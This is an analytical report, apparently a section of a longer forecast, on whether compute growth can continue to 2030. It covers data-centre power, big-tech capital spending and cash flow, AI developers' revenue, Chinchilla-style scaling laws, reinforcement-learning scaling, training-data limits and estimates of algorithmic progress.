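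Training across several sites mainly requires very fast links between them. Suppose a run of 2e29 FLOP trains a model with 40 trillion parameters on 800 trillion tokens, in ten million batches. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections to the model after each batch contain 640 trillion bits. Epoch AI expected links between data centres to carry at least 4e15 bits a second, so sending the corrections once would take about 0.16 seconds. A seven-month run allows nearly two seconds for each batch, so communication would slow training somewhat but not prevent it.

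Spreading a training run across data centres doesn't reduce the total power it needs. In 2024, Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 GW for AI by 2030. If one run could use 26% of that, the same share Epoch assumed for chips, it would have about 8 GW. In their joint study, Epoch and EPRI consider more than 50 GW plausible, and the same share of 50 GW would be 13 GW. Either amount would be enough for a 2e29 FLOP run if utilities and builders deliver the capacity on time. Bengio and colleagues still list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

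### Spending and cash flow

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, building and equipping the 6 GW for a 2030 run would cost about $230 billion. Most of the money so far has come from a few very profitable companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026 grew during the year, according to Fitzgerald's figures.

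| Company | Planned 2026 capex, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total is likely to reach $1 trillion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the large cloud companies.

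In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing 23%. It projected that spending would exceed operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion, bringing the total for the four to about minus $27 billion. Including Oracle would probably lower the total further, because Epoch found that Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash flow.

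Capital spending overtook operating cash flow two quarters earlier at Alphabet, and a year earlier at Meta, than each company's trend implied. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from building up stocks of AI chips for sale. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' combined operating cash flow still roughly matched their capital spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish financial site, puts the totals at $498 billion and $496.7 billion, respectively.

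These companies can report large profits even when their free cash flow is negative, because they pay for a server at once but spread its cost over several years in their accounts. To keep increasing their spending, though, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

### The turn to outside money

Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June the same five companies had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, which had cost them over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion.

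Investors have become less comfortable with this. Business Standard reports that the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after their October results. Cutting back quickly would be difficult, since Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. But none of the companies is close to running out of cash. Meta, for example, has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

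AI developers have less cash of their own, so they depend more on lenders. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. It did not have to find the money itself. In the largest deal, which Broadcom made with Apollo and Blackstone, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips.

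Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of this debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no guarantee and are repaid last, so they receive 8.5%. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deals are good evidence that lenders will finance tens of billions of dollars of equipment. But most of the financing for chips depended on a supplier's guarantee, and Google, which backs the buildings, is now spending more cash than it generates. It is less clear that suppliers could guarantee ten times as much.

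### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend and earn

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and its compute spending is growing about 4x a year. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3x a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Both companies' revenue has also grown quickly. The figures below are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its latest rate.

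| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to February 2026 | Over $25 billion | About $9 billion |
| May 2026 | — | Over $47 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion (unnamed sources) | Over $65 billion (one unnamed source) |

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI's figure comes from *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026), and Anthropic's comes from *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in late October, which should make its finances easier to check.

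### What a trillion dollars has to earn

If companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centres in one year, how much revenue do those data centres need? Alphabet's accounts give a starting point. About 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40. Suppose that the trillion dollars divides in the same way, that the buildings last 20 years, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The yearly payment needed to repay an investment with that return is:

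cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n is the number of years. This comes to $149 billion a year for the equipment and $41 billion for the buildings. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys about 26 GW, which costs roughly $24 billion a year to operate. The total is $214 billion a year.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed for a 10% return | Revenue needed for a 15% return |
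|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $214 billion | $251 billion |
| 3 years | $326 billion | $364 billion |

How long the equipment stays useful matters more than the return. Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that the cost of running models is falling so fast that existing chips may lose their value sooner than company accounts assume. A shortage of compute helps chips hold their value longer, because customers will then pay to use older ones.

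The $214 billion is the annual revenue that the owners of the data centres need. Developers who rent the compute also have other costs, such as staff. If the Reuters figure is right, Anthropic spends about 60% of its revenue on compute. At that ratio, customers would have to pay developers about $350 billion a year to cover the $214 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $135 billion a year on the latest figures, roughly four times as much as at the start of 2026. If that grew 3x a year, it would reach $350 billion in about ten months. At 1.5x a year, it would take more than two years. The revenue needed also rises, because each further trillion dollars of spending requires another $350 billion a year until the first chips wear out.

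Other companies earn money from AI too. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. These totals include ordinary cloud services. They also include what AI developers pay to rent compute, so adding them to the developers' revenue would count that money twice.

Dubach cites a similar test by David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm. Cahn calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, while Dubach put its actual revenue at $50–100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now seem to earn more than that, so the gap has narrowed, but the infrastructure has also grown.

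### Will the revenue come?

Optimists point out that customers already want more compute than companies can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the shortage by estimating how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumes that Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, runs on all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute.

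A model processes its whole input at once, at a speed limited mainly by how fast the chip can calculate. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, along with stored information about the text so far. A chip serving many users together can read the parameters once for all of them, but each user's stored information is separate and grows with the length of the text. Long tasks therefore use much more of a chip's time.

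Epoch adjusted its calculation to match 111 measurements of real systems. It found that the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, as might happen in long agent tasks. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, partly by calculating what usage would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple.

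These ranges allow for anything from ample supply to a severe shortage. But demand appears to be growing about 10x a year and supply only 3.4x. Even if all requests were short and demand started at the top of its range, supply would meet demand for only about a year and a half. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models people use today are, and a shortage would raise prices and push some users to smaller models.

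Signs of a compute shortage appeared in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at busy times, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant rose. If demand keeps exceeding supply, companies have good reason to keep building.

However, a shortage at today's prices doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the full cost. Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage in early 2026 came almost entirely from one use, software development, and that competition may leave AI developers selling a commodity at low margins. In that case, AI could be very useful and still earn too little to repay its investors. Some AI products also compete with their owners' existing businesses. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12% in the third quarter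 as users turned to AI-written summaries.

Revenue growth in 2026 supports the optimists so far, but on either view spending can't keep growing at 70% a year for long. At that rate, the four largest companies would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current US GDP. By the test above, that year's spending alone would require about $1.3 trillion of data-centre revenue every year. A lack of money could therefore slow the growth of compute before 2030, unless AI raises economic output enough to pay for the spending.

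## Does more compute keep buying more capability?

Buying more chips and power makes sense for developers only if the extra compute keeps improving their models. The main reason to expect continued improvement is a pair of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fitted to many small training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones.

### The two scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is an average penalty per token, and the penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next.

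"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute increased, as long as the other two weren't limiting it. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The paper concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

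Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

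The two teams disagreed mainly because they ended their training runs differently. Developers usually adjust a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller steps towards the end, which improves the final result. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and used losses measured partway through, before the steps had shrunk. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point, which made extra data seem to matter less than extra parameters. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

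Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the unavoidable part of the loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

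Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones are consistent with the 20 used to train Chinchilla.

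| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The correction affects forecasts that use the formula. With the new constants, the Direct Approach's example of a convincing research paper takes about 2e29 FLOP, a hundredth of what it takes with the old constants.

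### What ten times more compute buys

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so each compute budget has one best combination of model size and data. At that combination, the avoidable part of the loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.178 with the corrected constants. The table applies this to two tenfold increases in compute, one near the scale of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and one starting from Grok 4's estimated training compute.

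| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Training tokens | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.488 | 2.306 |
| 1e22 | 9 billion | 184 billion | 0.324 | 2.141 |
| 5e26 | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 0.047 | 1.864 |
| 5e27 | 7.5 trillion | 110 trillion | 0.031 | 1.848 |

The first increase lowers the total loss by 7% and the second by less than 1%. But each removes the same share of the avoidable loss, about a third.

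The lower half of the table goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is about as large as all the avoidable loss in the last row. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how much room for improvement is left at today's scale.

Developers no longer aim for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often train a smaller model on far more data than the compute-optimal formula gives, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500.

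### Steady progress or diminishing returns?

Kaplan and colleagues' results form a straight line over many orders of magnitude when plotted on logarithmic axes. Supporters of scaling see steady progress in that line, while Toby Ord sees severe diminishing returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he calculates, as Coveney and Succi do, that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it requires rises that fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of accuracy, but in his view they don't change how steeply compute rises with accuracy.

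Gwern Branwen replies in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scale have always diminished. By his definition, the phrase "diminishing returns" is informative only if new models do worse than the known power laws predict.

The million-fold figure also wrongly counts the unavoidable loss as error, as Coveney and Succi's argument does. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times as much compute. That is still a large increase, but at 5x a year, training compute grows by about that much in two and a half years.

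Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a bad investment. Its early supporters saw that companies could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that even modest improvements might be worth the price. A small reduction in loss could bring a much larger increase in economic value.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do, since most tokens have little bearing on whether an answer is right. Chinchilla's loss on a standard sample of web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but on a reading test for high-school students it scored 82.3% to Gopher's 71.6%. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A scaling law can predict the average improvement from a larger run, but not which skills will improve or whether they will include the ones human-level work requires.

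### The dispute over pretraining

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In a talk quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI engineer says the company trained the model across several clusters of chips because one wasn't enough. The results disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

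Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had focused on post-training, such as reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, wrote that the growth of pretraining had "stalled out".

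Developers may have stopped increasing pretraining compute because it no longer worked, or because other methods brought more improvement per dollar at the time. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* supports the second explanation. It uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute when methods stay nearly the same. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as that trend predicted, so it disappointed mainly by comparison with reasoning models, which had improved faster for less money. The test relies on one family of models and on public benchmarks, so it can't rule out smaller gains on other kinds of work.

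In 2026 developers returned to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology that a coming model, code-named Spud, was "a new pre-train" that would solve much harder problems (*Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*). The article places Spud in the same class of larger models as Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI finished pretraining Spud in late March, and *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5. Brockman was describing his own company's product before its release, so his remarks are evidence of what OpenAI intended but only weak evidence of what it achieved.

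Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models became public. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, considers this the first such confirmation from a company with closed models.

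The same figures help explain why pretraining had seemed to stall. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Most of the improvement between them must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

The sample was small and came from one company's code, which is a narrow sample of what people write. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which could affect the comparison. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Even if the acceleration is real, larger runs, better algorithms and better data would all lower the loss, and the published curve doesn't separate their effects. The curve is good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weaker evidence that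 extra compute caused the improvement.

### How reinforcement learning scales

A model learning mathematics through reinforcement learning might write 16 solutions to a problem, and a program then marks each one right or wrong. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report the first large public study of how reinforcement learning scales. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, minus 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, they measured how often the model solved the held-back problems.

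The success rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C hours of training, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's best method. At that value, twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, and ten times C_mid gives 99%. Beyond that, extra compute on the same setup adds almost nothing, so developers need a setup with a higher ceiling to improve further.

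Several changes raised the ceiling. Doing one sensitive calculation at higher numerical precision raised an early version's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer also helped, although it slowed the early part of training. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other changes only helped training reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who relied on short runs alone could choose the wrong method.

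Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 processor hours, and closely predicted the second half. Meta's pretraining run for Llama 3.1 405B took about 28 million hours on older chips, so this experiment was tiny by the standards of leading developers. They also measured success mainly on problems like those in the training set, and did not establish how well the gains carry over to other work.

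*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the success rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fit the data almost perfectly, because most runs end long before they reach a ceiling. In mathematics, both also predict results well up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they do less well in programming and planning. The formulas are useful for planning the next run, but much less useful for predicting a run a thousand times larger, where the S-shaped curve levels off and the simpler formula keeps rising.

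### Longer reasoning, and what the gains cost

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so an answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a one-token answer. The model can also use the written steps as memory, returning to intermediate results to check them or try another method. Reinforcement learning trains models to use the extra tokens productively.

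Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two ways of spending compute, using OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| What OpenAI increased | By how much | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at run time (o1) | 100x | 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100x | 33% to 66% |
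| Reinforcement learning (o1 and o3) | 10,000x | 26% to 88% |

For the same gain, compute must grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude in reinforcement learning as in reasoning, so a 10,000-fold increase in the former is worth a 100-fold increase in the latter. Ord thinks this is partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining it has something to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning a long solution may yield only a single right-or-wrong mark.

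He then estimates what it would take to match a jump such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came with about 100 times more pretraining compute. He thinks, based on earlier studies, that the amount of reasoning would have to grow about 1,000-fold for the same effect. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, from three to six, gives a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

This last figure depends heavily on the factor of 1,000. In the Hex experiments that Aschenbrenner cites, a 100-fold increase in training had the same effect as only about 250 times more compute during play. Using 250 instead of 1,000 reduces the figure from a million to about 60,000.

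At first, developers could improve models cheaply by scaling up reinforcement learning because they had used so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected other companies to make one or two more tenfold increases, after which reinforcement learning would no longer provide cheap gains. Models could still improve by reasoning for longer, but users pay for the extra reasoning every time they run the model.

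Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning, but disputes Ord's estimate and the idea that the cost will last. Ord's slopes come from a few points on a company's charts, and the slope also depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older method. If OpenAI's methods improved by the same factor, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold, though the experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs.

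Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million tokens, at a third of the cost. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

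Ord's argument is strongest on timing. Developers could at first multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning while barely increasing the total for training, but that had to end once reinforcement learning approached pretraining in compute. How much capability each further increase will add is much less certain, because the public evidence comes from a few OpenAI charts and some small experiments.

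### Will there be enough data?

The scaling formula also shows what happens if data runs out. Suppose a developer has trained a 2.3-trillion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as in the table above, and can't find more data. Making the model larger reduces only the second term of the formula, so even an infinitely large model would remove just half of the remaining avoidable loss.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. Epoch put the total in 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, after allowing for quality, access and repetition.

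At 20 tokens per parameter, the standard rule for training compute becomes:

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training compute therefore grows with the square of the amount of data. The low end of Epoch's data range would support a run of about 5e28 FLOP and the high end about 1e32, close to Epoch's own figures of 6e28 and 2e32. A run of 2e29 FLOP, the size Epoch considers feasible in 2030, would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the low end of the range.

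A run of Grok 4's size would need about 40 trillion tokens by the same rule. If pretraining compute grew fivefold a year from there, the data required would grow about 2.2-fold a year, passing the low end of Epoch's range in 2028 and the high end in 2033. By 2033 a single run would need more chips than exist, so data is likely to be the first limit only if the low end of the range is closer to correct.

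Developers can stretch their data by training on it more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only a single pass through the data, although they went through Wikipedia, a small, high-quality source, 3.4 times. Aschenbrenner says repetition stops helping after about 16 passes. Sixteen passes through the 30 trillion deduplicated tokens in Common Crawl would total 480 trillion tokens, near the bottom of Epoch's range, but would help less than 480 trillion new tokens because models learn less from later passes.

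Models can generate synthetic data without a fixed limit, and Epoch speculates that this could substantially increase the supply of training data. Synthetic data works best where something outside the model can check the result, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can reject wrong solutions. A large model can also write examples of good reasoning to train a smaller one, though Epoch notes that small models trained heavily this way are more brittle.

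A model that trains on its own output risks learning its own mistakes unless that output is checked. Checkable problems can also run short. Khatri and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same set of problems and dropped any that it already solved at least 90% of the time, since it had little left to learn from them. A stronger model therefore needs a steady supply of harder problems. Proofs and computer programs are much easier to check than business plans or research projects whose results take years to appear.

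### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can and can't show

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and harder tests extend the scale as models master the older ones. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a score of 167 for that model in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a slowdown.

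The index can't show how much of this came from compute, because compute, algorithms and data all improved together. Suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year and better algorithms had the effect of another threefold increase. Each tenfold increase in the two combined would then be worth about 12 points. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would still rise by nearly 6 points a year. The trend fits equally well if compute caused all of the gain. In that case, each tenfold increase in compute would be worth 20 points, and the index would stop rising when compute stopped growing.

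GPT-5 set a record on the index with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and scores rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. So growth in pretraining compute can't explain most of the gain in those years. Compute for reinforcement learning, experiments and longer reasoning may explain much of it, but companies publish too little about these to say how much. The index also has no score that marks human-level AI, so even a steady trend couldn't show how much more compute it would take to get there.

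## How far can better algorithms replace compute?

Developers reduce the compute a model needs by redesigning the network, cleaning up the training data or changing how training adjusts the parameters. Many forecasters assume that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 each year. If that continued for ten years, matching one of today's models would take about 59,000 times less compute. But estimates range from under 2x to 60x a year, and much of the gain may depend on compute growing too.

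### How researchers measure the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old and new designs and compare the compute they need. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it classified photographs as accurately as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved roughly 1.7x a year.

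Retraining large language models this way would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed published results instead in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law that accounts for better algorithms to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction each year, which forecasters usually round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

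Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 38 benchmarks. They assume that:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's score and F is its training compute. The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of:

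e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Plausible estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1x to 50x a year. The range is this wide mostly because k, which reflects how much extra compute improves scores, is so uncertain. Llama 2's k of 0.20 implies progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies 20x. A lower k implies faster progress because if extra compute explains less of the gain in scores, better algorithms must explain more. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much and trust its result less.

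The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell by a median of 16x a year across levels, and by 60x a year in an average weighted by the researcher's judgement. The researcher expected the true rate to be 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

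These rates are higher partly because a developer who wants to match last year's best model can copy published methods and train on text generated by the stronger model. Newer models also reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The rates also depend on which models are included. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter points out that the data exclude closed models whose compute nobody has estimated. If the first model on the list to reach a given level was inefficient, later models look like a larger improvement than they were.

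Catch-up rates help predict how soon human-level AI would become cheap once someone builds it, but we need the slower rate at the frontier to predict when someone will build it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the frontier rate between 3x and 4x a year, including a guess by Amodei, but doubts that their agreement means much. One is based on text prediction and another on the falling price of open models, so they don't measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and suggests that much of the gain may come from better data.

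### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that better algorithms improve efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to find the individual improvements behind the 2024 estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

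They began with a small Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, and retrained it with older parts, usually changing one at a time:

- the activation function, which determines how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input
- the positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range
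- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter adjustments are at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the procedure that calculates those adjustments.

Most of the newer parts saved less than a factor of 2. With all of them, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei's remark that leading companies often find savings of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Those savings may also overlap, so the total could be much less than their product.

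Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better data and about 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total came to about 76x, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew only because the training runs were larger. The advantage from the smaller improvements didn't grow this way, since a Transformer with older parts gained about as much from extra compute as a modern one.

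Extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the trend makes the early Transformer 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised saves another 3.7x at that scale, and the remaining improvements save 2.6x:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

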